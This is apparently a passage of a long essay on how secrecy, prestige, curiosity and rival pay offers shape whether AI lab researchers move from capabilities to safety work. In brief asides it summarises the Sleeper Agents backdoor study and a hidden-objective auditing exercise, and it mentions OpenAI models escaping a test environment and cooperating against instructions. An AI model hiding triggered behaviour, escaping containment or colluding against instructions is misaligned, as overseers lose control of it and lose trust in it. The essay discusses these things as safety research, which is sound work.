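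Under new publication rules, DeepMind could hold back strategically sensitive papers on generative AI for six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* reports that DeepMind also blocked some papers entirely, including ones with sensitive information about its Gemini models. The Transformer paper, which Google researchers published in 2017, introduced the design behind almost all of today's language models, including those of Google's rivals. "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now," a DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times, as quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. DeepMind said it was still committed to publishing research.

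Safety researchers can still publish a good deal. In December 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 50 posts on alignment, 35 on interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and 39 from the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. It had no section for pretraining. Post counts are a poor measure of quality, and Anthropic chooses what to put on its website. But alignment researchers there can build a public record, which pretraining researchers mostly can't.

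Secrecy also affects some safety research. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind had held back work showing weaknesses in Google's models or in OpenAI's. Finding weaknesses is a large part of safety work, and a company has the most reason to hide the serious ones.

DeepMind's contracts also forbid staff to criticise the company, even after they leave. By November 2026 researchers there were petitioning to remove the clause so they could discuss AI's risks, according to a Washington Post report relayed in The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. Google said it did not plan to enforce the clause against former staff. It has started leaving the clause out of new contracts but has not changed the old ones. One employee suggested that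 an unenforceable clause was meant "to basically intimidate people".

### Does secrecy make safety work more attractive?

Researchers who want public credit but can't publish capabilities research might turn to safety, where they can still write papers. But they might also come to care less about papers, because colleagues inside a lab can see who solved a difficult problem in training, and a successful launch shows everyone else that the team did well.

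DeepMind gives some evidence for the second possibility. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports interviews in which current and former staff described a lab that had organised itself more tightly around improving and selling Gemini. A former engineer said that people who joined before 2023 had expected a research lab, and "suddenly they were asked to build products for Google". AlphaFold2, DeepMind's protein-structure system, led to a Nobel Prize, yet DeepMind moved most of the researchers behind it to other work within about a year, some of it on Gemini.

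Some researchers reacted by leaving. In mid-2023 DeepMind hired about twelve researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two, according to Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks people in these roles at ten companies. Zeki's founder links the change to the stricter publication rules. However, of those who left in the latest year, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI. Both companies also keep their main training methods secret, so the people who joined them probably did not leave mainly to publish capabilities research. Staff also told Nolan about low morale, large cash offers and the appeal of stock in companies that had not yet gone public.

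Nobody seems to have counted how many capabilities researchers switched to safety after the rules changed. The evidence suggests that secrecy has mostly moved prestige towards products and internal results, and has pushed some people who wanted open-ended research to found their own companies. Secrecy may still have drawn a few people into safety work who don't show up in figures like Zeki's.

### What scientists have paid for the freedom to publish

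In an older study, *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, Stern (2004) estimated how much this freedom is worth to scientists by examining whether companies that let them take part in open science pay them less. These companies might pay less because scientists like publishing enough to give up money for it, or more if open science makes research more productive and scientists get a share of the gains.

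The best scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom, so comparing different people's salaries can't settle this. Stern instead compared offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship at leading universities and medical centres. The main sample had 164 job offers to 66 people, each of whom had more than one. If a biologist had one offer that allowed publication and another that did not, the difference in salary could not come from a difference in ability.

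Across all the offers, jobs that allowed publication paid slightly more, though the relationship was weak. But when Stern compared offers made to the same person, those that allowed publication paid less, by an estimated 0.19 in the logarithm of salary, or about 17%. A biologist offered $100,000 by a company that banned publication could therefore expect about $83,000 from one that allowed it. The economist Heidi Williams rounds the estimate to 20% in her lecture notes, *Scientific workforce* (Williams, 2015). The result was similar when Stern left out the academic jobs.

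In the invented comparison of four options, a researcher who moved to safety work lost standing worth half a year's pay. If freedom to publish is worth 17% of pay, it adds up to about half a year's pay over three years, which cancels that loss. The sceptical researcher in that comparison would still prefer capabilities work, but by half as much as before.

This may be too generous. Stern studied base salaries, but stock made up nearly two thirds of average pay at OpenAI's British subsidiary. If the discount applies only to salary, the freedom to publish is worth less than a fifth of a year's pay over the three years. People who work on secret projects at a frontier lab have also accepted jobs without much freedom to publish, so they probably care about it less than most scientists do. Stern also found that employers who let scientists choose their own projects tended to pay less, which suggests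 that scientists value that choice, and a reassigned researcher might lose it while gaining the right to publish.

Williams also points out that the biologists may have accepted lower pay as an investment in their careers rather than for recognition itself, since a list of publications shows future employers how good a scientist is. If lab researchers think the same way, they will care mainly about how much later employers will value papers on safety.

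### The cost of starting again in a new field

A senior researcher who moves to safety work may also do less impressive research at first. Ryan Hill, Yian Yin and colleagues studied this problem across science in *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025), using roughly 26 million papers published from 1970 to 2020 and more than a million American patents.

Each paper received a score between 0 and 1 based on how the journals it cited compared with those the same researcher had cited in recent work. The score is 0 if the mix of journals is identical and 1 if no journal appears in both. For example, if a researcher's earlier references were split evenly between journals A and B, and a new paper's references are split evenly between B and C, the score is 0.5.

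The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less likely they were to produce a hit, meaning a paper among the 5% most cited in its field and year. About 7.4% of the papers closest to a researcher's earlier work were hits, compared with 2.2% of those furthest from it. The penalty applied to senior and junior scientists alike and had grown over five decades.

The table shows what these rates would mean for someone who writes ten papers after a move, if each paper's chance of being a hit is independent of the others.

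| Distance from earlier work | Chance that one paper is a hit | Chance of at least one hit in ten papers |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 7.4% | 54% |
| Average for all papers | 5% | 40% |
| Largest | 2.2% | 20% |

A capabilities researcher with a string of famous results could therefore expect fewer of them in a distant field. This may be partly because people whose work is going badly have more reason to switch fields. Hill and colleagues tried to account for that by studying unexpected events that pushed scientists out of one area or drew them into another, and still found a substantial penalty for moving. One of these events was COVID-19. Papers about the disease were cited unusually often, but among them, those by authors from more distant fields still tended to do worse.

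Researchers disagree about the size and even the direction of the effect. *Become a better you* (2021) compared scientists' later papers with their own earlier ones and found that those who changed direction most also had the largest gains in citations. The gains were relative, though, so a scientist whose early papers were rarely cited could show a large gain just by becoming average. In *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an anonymous reviewer of an earlier version of Hill's study praised the data but thought the study neglected the benefits of pivoting. The reviewer also questioned the use of journals instead of fields to measure distance.

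That last criticism matters for AI because papers on capabilities and on safety often appear at the same few conferences and cite much of the same work, so the distance between them might be small by this measure. The skills also overlap. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), by Paul Christiano and colleagues, came partly from an interest in safety, and labs later used the method to make chatbots useful. A researcher who only switches from one kind of reinforcement learning to another may be closer to the top row of the table than the bottom one.

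Other moves require much more learning, such as when an engineer who makes training faster wants to do original work on how models represent deception. Help from someone established in the new field may make such a move easier. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) found that applicants for doctoral programmes were also penalised for changing discipline, but that the penalty was about three quarters smaller if someone who published in the new discipline recommended them. The paper describes this evidence as only suggestive, and a senior researcher is in a very different position from a student. Still, a well-known safety researcher could plausibly help a newcomer gain acceptance by working with them.

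Citations are also a poor measure of standing inside a company. Managers can see useful work that never becomes a paper, and a lab could promise people credit before it reassigns them. But researchers would still lose seniority in a mass reassignment. Someone who used to direct a large training run might have to take advice from a safety researcher who was far less prominent a month earlier.

### Who gets the credit when an AI finds the result

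All of this assumes that people do the research. On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The problem asks whether a certain kind of operation on an infinite-dimensional space must keep some smaller part of that space within itself, and the answer is no. Anthropic credited an internal Claude research model with the paper and its computer-checkable proof, and said that its own researchers read and confirmed the work and improved its presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes how Go Check Yourself, a website that re-runs such proofs, rebuilt this one and passed it through three separate checking programs.

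No human mathematician at Anthropic can claim that discovery. The people who trained the model probably gain the most standing from it, and they have to share the credit with a large team. If more results come about this way, a researcher will gain less from having a clever idea and more from belonging to the group that built the best model. That would make capabilities work more attractive, at least to people near the centre of a big training run, while those further away might have little credit left to claim.

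AI systems can also do safety research, where the same problem arises. But nothing can establish that a model is safe in the way a program can check a mathematical proof. Deciding what to test and whether to believe the results may therefore depend on human judgement for longer, and people who do it well could still earn recognition. This is a guess about how credit will develop, and one mathematical result is weak evidence for it.

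### How a crisis would change the value of safety work

In an internal crisis, concern for their standing probably makes researchers less willing to move to safety work. A researcher who joins a secret safety project can't publish the findings or tell friends at other labs about the work. A future employer may see the move as a demotion or an unexplained gap in the researcher's record. The few colleagues who know about the danger may admire the researcher for helping, but those who stay on capabilities work can still look forward to credit for the next launch.

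That advantage depends on labs launching their models. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, Axios reported in November 2026 that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and even whether to train new ones. If a lab stopped releasing its best models, its capabilities researchers would lose much of their public credit, so they would lose less standing by moving to safety.

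In a disputed crisis, a researcher's standing depends on whose opinion matters to them. Curi reports that several colleagues still at Anthropic endorsed Coxon's concerns after he resigned. So a warning can win respect within a lab, though people who think the danger is exaggerated may see it as poor judgement. A researcher who moves off capabilities work at this stage can at least publish more, because the danger is no longer secret.

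In *The most influential COVID-19 articles*, Ahmad, Degiannis and colleagues reviewed 100 papers and concluded that early work in a pandemic can gain many citations whatever its level of evidence. If a dispute about AI worked the same way, it would attract ambitious researchers to safety work, but some would rush out weak results.

Safety could become the most honoured work in the field once the danger is widely acknowledged. A researcher who cared only about prestige would then want to move to safety, and might be embarrassed to stay on capabilities work. During the pandemic, scientists in many other fields quickly became interested in COVID-19. *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* describes this as an "all hands on deck" response and warns that many of the new authors may have lacked the right expertise. An AI lab might likewise have plenty of volunteers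 for safety work but too few people who could supervise them.

The greatest honours might still go to people who were working on the problem before the crisis. Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman won a Nobel Prize in 2023 for work behind the mRNA vaccines that they had done long before the pandemic. Attention may also fade. *Global Trends in Highly Cited Studies in COVID-19 Research* found that the number of highly cited papers on the disease rose sharply, peaked at the end of 2021 and then declined. A capabilities researcher who expects the danger to be widely accepted one day has a selfish reason to switch to working on it while it is still disputed. But if the alarm proves false, they will have given up a place on the next big model for work that few people remember.

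## Interest in the research problem itself

A researcher who has enough money and doesn't care about fame may still want to keep training larger models because the work is absorbing. Psychologists call this intrinsic motivation, because the reward comes from the activity itself. Pay, promotion and praise are extrinsic rewards, which other people provide after judging the result.

Sauermann and Cohen (2010), in *What Makes Them Tick?*, point out that an intrinsic reward depends on the match between a person and a problem, so the same task can delight one employee and bore another. People also tend to enjoy problems more when they choose them themselves. A researcher ordered to move to safety work might therefore get less enjoyment from a problem they would have happily volunteered to work on.

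### Why capabilities work is absorbing

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi, who studied how people lose themselves in activities such as chess and surgery, found that it helps to have a clear goal, immediate feedback and a challenge that matches one's skill. Capabilities work often offers all of these. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and researchers can watch a single number, the loss, which measures how badly it predicts. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss falls smoothly as computing power increases:

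loss ∝ (computing power)^−0.05

Doubling the computing power multiplies the loss by 2^−0.05, a drop of roughly 3%. A researcher with a new idea can try it on small models within hours or days, see whether the loss curve moves, and estimate its effect at a larger scale. If the idea still looks good, the lab may test it on one of the largest computing clusters in the world.

Some people do this kind of work for fun. In 2024 the researcher Keller Jordan started a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible on eight chips. Contestants cut the record from 45 minutes to under three in about a year, though there was no prize money. Recognition was probably part of the appeal, and OpenAI later hired Jordan, but so many people probably wouldn't have worked on cutting seconds from a training run if they found it dull.

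Safety researchers often have no number they can trust in the same way. In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only when the prompt contained a trigger. They then searched for other prompts that caused the misbehaviour and trained the models not to misbehave on them. The models' scores on those prompts improved, but they still misbehaved when given the original trigger. A researcher who didn't know about the trigger would have thought the training had worked.

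But some safety problems are as easy to score as anything in capabilities work. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), OpenAI researchers studied how people might supervise an AI system more capable than themselves, by having a weak model label the training data for a stronger one. They measured how much of the gap between the two models the strong one recovered:

gap recovered = (result with weak labels − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score)

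If the weak model scores 60% and the strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels, a strong model that scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels has recovered half of the gap. A reinforcement learning researcher could start trying to raise that fraction on the first day.

Other safety projects resemble detective work. In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams of researchers to find it, and three succeeded. Work on jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, also gives quick feedback, because an attack either works or fails.

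A lab could try to keep reassigned researchers interested by starting them on problems where progress is easy to score. The risk is that too many would choose these problems and few would work on vaguer questions, such as whether the lab could safely resume training.

### What scientists say they want

Sauermann and Cohen studied 1,707 scientists and engineers with American doctorates who worked in research and development at private companies. In surveys in 2001 and 2003, the participants rated the importance of seven job features from 1 (not important at all) to 4 (very important).

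| Feature of a job | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Intellectual challenge | 3.75 |
| Independence | 3.56 |
| Salary | 3.49 |
| Opportunities for advancement | 3.42 |
| Job security | 3.40 |
| Level of responsibility | 3.35 |
| Contribution to society | 3.25 |

Intellectual challenge ranked first and contribution to society last, which suggests that a lab might recruit more people to safety work by describing an interesting problem than by appealing to the public good. The gaps are small, though, and people may exaggerate motives that sound admirable. How much people valued challenge also had almost no correlation with how much they valued salary.

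These preferences were fairly stable, with 77% of respondents giving intellectual challenge the same rating two years later. If AI researchers are similar, a crisis probably won't change how much they want intellectual challenge, though it could change which problems offer it.

Motives were also related to performance. Scientists who scored one standard deviation higher on a combined measure of how much they valued challenge and independence had about 19% more patent applications, compared with about 16% more for a similar difference in how much they valued salary. Working longer hours explained very little of this, so Sauermann and Cohen suspect that motives affect how people work more than how long. *Taste for Science, Academic Boundary Spanning and Inventive Performance of Scientists* likewise found that industrial researchers who care about challenge, independence and contributing to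 society produce more novel and influential patents. A researcher who accepts reassignment but finds the new work boring might therefore work full days and still contribute much less than before.

People who choose industry may be less attached to pure science than their colleagues at universities. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, surveyed more than 400 doctoral students in science and engineering. Those who preferred a career in industry cared less about independence, publishing, peer recognition and basic research, and more about salary, access to resources and work close to a finished product. Frontier labs offer plenty of all three, and a safety project with few chips and no product would suit such people badly.

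Recent surveys don't settle how much curiosity motivates AI researchers at frontier labs. In a survey by the AI company G42, half of the AI experts with at least three years in technology said they had chosen a technology career because they were interested in hands-on experience with AI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 AI researchers from the summer of 2024, but it covered their worries instead of their motives. Only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry, and 4% named alignment and control. These answers are a poor guide to current opinion inside the labs because they are more than two years old and about three quarters of the respondents worked at universities or research organisations.

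The best recent evidence about the labs comes from interviews, including those the journalist Jasmine Sun conducted off the record with frontier lab researchers. Sun spoke in June 2026 with Zershaaneh Qureshi of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, a summary of their conversation, lists three main motives: hope for enormous benefits, a belief that someone will build superintelligence anyway, and a wish to secure a financial stake in the future. The Verge's *Money no longer matters to AI’s top talent* describes ideology and mission as stronger motives than pay.

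Sun doesn't list curiosity, but it appears in her stories. One influential person in AI told her he was much more interested in what AIs would do with each other in a thousand years than in what would happen to humans next year. She doesn't think such indifference is common in the labs. People may also mention curiosity less often than mission because it sounds like a poor excuse for building something dangerous.

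Attachment to work isn't unique to researchers. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Most would leave their jobs if they could receive their current salary as a guaranteed income, but a fifth would stay even if offered up to 120% of it. This attachment was about equally common at all income levels. If a lab halted training and sent its researchers home on full pay, some would probably still be unhappy.

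### What it takes to change a scientist's topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much funding it takes to get scientists to change direction. The study is based on data about grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. Scientists can propose almost any medical topic in open competition, or they can answer a request for applications, for which the NIH sets aside money to study a subject it chooses. NIH staff told Myers that they often used these requests to fill gaps in the research they were funding, much as a lab in a crisis would want people to work on neglected safety problems.

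Myers used software to compare the text of each request with a scientist's earlier publications, and gave each pair a similarity score. A simplified version of the model is:

chance of applying = a + b × similarity + c × money + d × expected competitors

The last term is included because a larger sum of money attracts more applicants, which puts some scientists off. Leaving it out would understate how much scientists care about money. The ratio of b to c shows how much extra money makes up for a less familiar topic. Suppose, using invented figures, that one more point of similarity raises the chance of applying by 0.2 percentage points, and an extra $1 million raises it by 0.1. The agency would then have to add $2 million to attract a scientist whose work was one point less similar.

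Even small changes of direction were expensive. A change of one standard deviation required four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the working paper's abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). In Myers's examples, for a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, that is roughly the difference between next testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys and testing one against the monkey relative of HIV. Myers's lecture slides, *The Economics of Science* (2024), put the elasticity at about 0.1, so 10% more expected funding moves a scientist's topic by only about 1%.

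The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the study, reports that similarity to their past work had much more influence than money on whether scientists applied. Being among the 1% of scientists whose work was closest to a request had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

The $1 million can't be used as an estimate of what it would take to move a researcher inside an AI lab. It combines several things, including new equipment, new skills and the loss of a preferred topic, and Myers doesn't separate them. A biologist may need instruments that cost more than $100,000 each, while an AI researcher who changes projects can usually keep using the same chips and much of the same code. The money also funds research rather than going to the scientist personally. The scientists who ignored a request could carry on as before,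 but a lab employee who refuses reassignment may have to defy a manager or resign. However, some moves from capabilities to safety would be much bigger than a switch between vaccines.

A good match between researchers and problems probably matters at an AI lab too. A lab could give people safety problems close to their old work and leave the most unfamiliar ones to volunteers. Since the NIH was offering research funds, the closest equivalent at a lab would be a large computing budget for safety projects, not a bonus. The NIH requests may also have attracted more productive scientists, by enough to outweigh the extra cost, so a well-funded invitation would not necessarily attract only people who lack better options.

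### Why most scientists stayed on the Manhattan Project

Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bombs joined the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944, an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. Few people at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the weapons, learned of this at the time. But everyone there knew of Germany's surrender in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test, and they kept working.

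Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, had already left. In his 1985 essay *Leaving the bomb project*, he describes hearing the project's military head, General Leslie Groves, say at dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Later that year James Chadwick, who led the British team, told him that Germany had apparently given up its own bomb project. Rotblat asked to leave and was gone by Christmas. He agreed not to tell his colleagues the real reason, and said he was worried about his wife in Poland.

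Rotblat thought scientific curiosity was the most common reason that scientists with moral concerns stayed. They wanted to find out whether their calculations were right, and put off the debate about using the bomb until after the test. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared that leaving would damage their careers. But Rotblat thought that most scientists had no moral concerns and were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

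Robert Wilson, who led the experimental physics division, later recalled calling a meeting at Los Alamos before the end of the war to discuss what the bomb would do to civilisation. J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, argued there that the world needed to know about the bomb before governments founded the United Nations. That persuaded Wilson to continue. In the documentary *The Day After Trinity* (1981), he said he could not understand why he hadn't walked away when Germany was defeated. Leaving "simply was not in the air", he said, and he knew of nobody who had done it, which Rotblat's promise of silence helps explain.

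Richard Feynman, then a young physicist at the laboratory, gave a similar account in a 1981 BBC interview. He said he had joined because of the German threat, but it never occurred to him to reconsider when Germany fell. Elsewhere he recalled that the work had become exciting and enjoyable, and that he had stopped thinking about why he was doing it.

J. Robert Oppenheimer told his 1954 security hearing that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only after it has worked. He said this had happened with the atomic bomb, but he was mainly explaining why he had changed his mind about the hydrogen bomb. In 1949 he had chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build one, when the available design looked clumsy and might not have worked. By 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam had found a much better design,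 and Oppenheimer said the committee would probably have written a different report if it had known of it. However, he was defending himself against suspicions of disloyalty, so he had good reason to present his earlier opposition as a technical judgement.

Curiosity alone doesn't explain why people stayed at Los Alamos. The war with Japan was still going on, and many of the laboratory's workers were soldiers who couldn't resign. The scientists also seem to have been attached to the project as a whole, since they had shown they would give up a favourite problem for its sake. In the summer of 1944 they discovered that their planned design would not work with plutonium, and within weeks Oppenheimer reorganised much of the laboratory around implosion, a different and messier design. That should have been much harder if they had cared only about their own research problems.

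Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, which had finished most of its main work earlier, did more to organise against using the bomb without warning. In July 1945 about 70 of them signed a petition by the physicist Leo Szilard. They may have had more time to think, which would fit Wilson's and Feynman's memories of Los Alamos. Most of these accounts date from decades later, so I would not rely on them alone, but momentum and duty seem to explain best why so few people considered leaving. Curiosity seems to have mattered more to those who had doubts, because it gave them a reason to wait for the test.

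The move to implosion is an encouraging sign that an AI lab could manage a mass reassignment, but everyone reassigned then was still working towards the same bomb. Capabilities researchers moved to safety work would have to put a different goal first, which is more worrying. Some might accept this easily if they saw safety as part of building a better model, as OpenAI's merger of its safety and research departments implies. Others might carry on with a large training run because it was nearly finished, and promise themselves to think about the danger once they had the result.

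### Would a crisis make safety work more interesting?

A serious incident can turn a vague safety problem into a concrete one. Before OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment, a researcher studying how agents might cooperate against instructions would have had to invent examples. Afterwards, the company had a real case to reconstruct and could test whether a change in training stopped it from happening again. In an internal crisis, only the lab's own staff can work on such a problem, which may attract people who would never otherwise have chosen safety work. But managers who restrict the details to a small group also hide the most interesting part of the problem from everyone they might want to recruit.

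Once the danger is public but disputed, sceptics may find safety work interesting too. Someone who thinks the alarm is exaggerated could enjoy trying to prove it, and the attempt would be useful safety work whatever the result. If the danger becomes widely acknowledged, labs may also give safety teams enough computing power for the large experiments that only capabilities teams could run before.

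A model dangerous enough to cause a crisis is probably also the most impressive one the lab has built, so the crisis could make capabilities work more interesting as well as safety work. In the invented comparison of four options, interest was worth 1 for capabilities work and 0.5 for safety work, and the sceptical researcher preferred to stay by 5 to 4. If the crisis raises interest in safety work to 1, the sceptic prefers to stay by only 5 to 4.5. If it also raises interest in capabilities work to 1.5, the totals become 5.5 to 4.5, and the sceptic is as reluctant to move as before.

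Which effect is stronger probably depends on what caused the danger. If a familiar kind of model fails in a new way, the failure may be the most interesting problem at the lab. If the danger comes from a new training method that works much better than expected, many researchers will want to see how far it goes, and Oppenheimer's change of mind suggests that some earlier objections would weaken too. A lab could reduce that incentive by giving safety teams early access to its best models, so that researchers wouldn't have to stay on capabilities work to study them.

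Researchers can also become more interested in a problem after they start working on it. Myers found that scientists who won the targeted grants tended to continue in their new direction. Some reassigned researchers might likewise come to prefer safety work, so a lab that expected them all back when training resumed could lose part of its capabilities team.

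## Offers from rival companies

A researcher who is reassigned but wants to keep building larger models can look for that work at another lab. Rivals already compete hard for these researchers when there is no crisis, and a few reported offers have been worth hundreds of millions of dollars. An offer of that size easily replaces the stock a researcher would lose by leaving. A rival would probably have to pay more to hire someone who thinks the work is dangerous, but the extra may be small compared with what it can afford.

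### Why one researcher can be worth so much

Much of what researchers know about training a frontier model is unpublished. A paper may explain a method that worked, but it rarely lists the methods that failed or the early signs that a large run is about to go wrong. Now that labs publish less, hiring the people who did the work is one of the few lawful ways to learn these things. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) adds that the most wanted researchers have good judgement about which ideas to pursue and can attract other sought-after scientists. When one of them moves to a rival, several others may therefore follow.

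Failed training runs are also expensive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a run costs $500 million and has a 20% chance of failing halfway through, which wastes $250 million. A specialist who cuts that chance to 10% saves an average of $25 million per run. With two runs a year, that comes to $200 million over four years.

*AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁明亮Seerning, 2026), a commentary on AI pay, argues that companies set their bids by asking how much they would lose if a competitor got the person. The researcher's current employer can make the same calculation. If two labs each value a researcher at $200 million, the bidding can approach that sum even if the researcher would have worked for a small fraction of it. The price also depends on how much money the buyers have. The four largest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and other capital projects in 2026,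 so even a nine-figure pay package is a small item in their budgets.

### What Meta offered in 2025

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, began personally recruiting for a new superintelligence group in mid-2025. On June 17, Sam Altman of OpenAI said on a podcast that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million and even larger annual pay, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says Meta Offered OpenAI Staffers $100 Million Bonuses* (2025). He added that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted.

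Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told employees nine days later that Altman was "just being dishonest" to suggest that everyone got such an offer. *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'* (Shibu, 2025) reports that he also accused Altman of making counter-offers to keep people. But Bosworth conceded that Meta had offered some recruits $100 million in total pay, according to a Wired report cited in *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. So the two companies disagreed more about the form of the money and how many people were offered it than about whether Meta had made offers of that size.

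The table compares the best-known reports with what the people involved have confirmed. Most of the reported sums come from Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025).

| Recipient | Reported offer | What the people involved have said |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff | Signing bonuses of up to $100 million | Meta acknowledged some offers of $100 million in total pay |
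| Three researchers at OpenAI's Zurich office | Signing bonuses of $100 million | One of them, Lucas Beyer, called the report "fake news"; all three joined Meta |
| Matt Deitke, aged 24 | $250 million over four years, with up to $100 million in the first | Meta declined to discuss recruits' pay |
| Andrew Tulloch | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | Meta called the report "inaccurate and ridiculous" |

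Wired also reported that Meta offered between $200 million and more than $1 billion to several people at Tulloch's company, Thinking Machines Lab, and that all of them refused. A Meta spokesman replied that Meta had approached only "a handful" of people there and made one sizeable offer (TechRepublic, *Meta's Reported Billion-Dollar AI Poaching Attempt Failed*, 2025).

Nobody has disclosed how much any of these people received. The largest totals include stock whose value can fall, and bonuses that depend on results or on staying for years. Pay for less famous staff is far lower. A recruiter told Business Insider that he got the attention of ordinary staff at Thinking Machines by offering $1.5 million in cash "and up", when the company advertised engineering salaries of $350,000 to $475,000.

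### Andrew Tulloch and the founders of Thinking Machines Lab

Andrew Tulloch worked at Meta for 11 years, left for OpenAI in 2023, and then co-founded Thinking Machines with Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Meta tried to buy the company, but Murati refused. Tulloch also turned down Meta's offer, but he rejoined Meta a few months later, in October 2025, for an undisclosed sum. *Andrew Tulloch leaves Thinking Machines Lab for Meta* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that Thinking Machines said he had left "for personal reasons".

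Andrew Tulloch stayed at Meta for about 11 months. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reported on September 9 that he had put off leaving until Meta launched its AI assistant, Muse, on September 8. The Wall Street Journal then reported that he was going to Anthropic, though neither company had confirmed this when The Next Web published *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*. Waiting for the launch suggests that he cared about finishing the project or getting credit for it, unless he also had a payment due. He left long before a six-year package would normally have paid out in full.

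Thinking Machines lost many more of its early staff in 2026. In January, co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, another early employee. The two companies gave conflicting accounts of Zoph's exit. By May, 13 of the 42 founding staff had left, seven for Meta, five for OpenAI and one for Elon Musk's xAI, according to Business Insider's *Mira Murati's AI dream team got their stock options* (2026). One of those who left said some offers reached hundreds of millions of dollars in cash and stock over several years.

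Many of the founding staff were reaching their one-year vesting cliff around this time, and sources told Business Insider that this had encouraged departures. A cliff can keep people for a year and then give them all a reason to consider other offers in the same few weeks. But Tulloch left about eight months after the company launched. Unless he had special terms, he gave up shares a few months from vesting, and Meta's offer was good enough to make up for it.

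OpenAI may have hired from Thinking Machines partly to harm a competitor. The Decoder reported that Thinking Machines was trying to raise money at a $50 billion valuation in January and that the departures worried investors. Kahn and Goldman (2026), in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup*, quote a former OpenAI researcher who suspected that OpenAI had seen a chance to disrupt the fundraising. This is one person's guess, and the same person thought most people left for the money. Kahn and Goldman also mention limited computing power and uncertainty about the company's products as possible reasons for leaving.

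High pay didn't keep everyone at their next employer either. By September, Zoph had moved to Google and Metz to Meta, according to 凤凰网科技's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026). Lilian Weng, another Thinking Machines co-founder, resigned in July because of stress and illness. Within days she rejoined OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones (Constantin, 2026, *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days*). In 2024, Google spent more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the Transformer paper, and part of his start-up's team, but he left for OpenAI less than two years later.

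Thinking Machines had more than quadrupled its staff to over 150 by May, and its new chief technology officer came from Meta. A lab can replace people who leave, though the replacements may not know the same things.

### How often researchers change labs

Zeki Data has the best recent figures on movement between labs, drawn from public information about 20,900 people. For each person who left in 2025, Anthropic hired 22, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3, according to Nolan. These ratios depend heavily on growth. If two labs with 1,000 researchers each lose 100 in a year, and one hires 1,000 while the other hires 200, their ratios are 10 to 1 and 2 to 1, even though people are equally likely to leave either lab.

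Retention is a better guide to how strongly a lab holds its staff. In 2025 the investment firm SignalFire calculated that 80% of new employees at Anthropic were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta, as Dataconomy's *Is artificial intelligence actually killing all the entry-level tech jobs* (2025) reported. If people left at a steady rate, these figures imply annual losses of about 11%, 12%, 18% and 20%. For comparison, SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) puts turnover among engineers at large technology companies at about 9% a year.

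Meta's figures worsened after its recruiting campaign. The recruitment firm People in AI estimated in August 2026 that Meta had hired 778 research scientists over the previous year and lost 785, about 19% of its total. 宁明亮Seerning, who relays these estimates, warns that they rely on what people write on LinkedIn and are useful only for rough comparisons. Still, they give little reason to think that Meta's high offers made its research staff more loyal.

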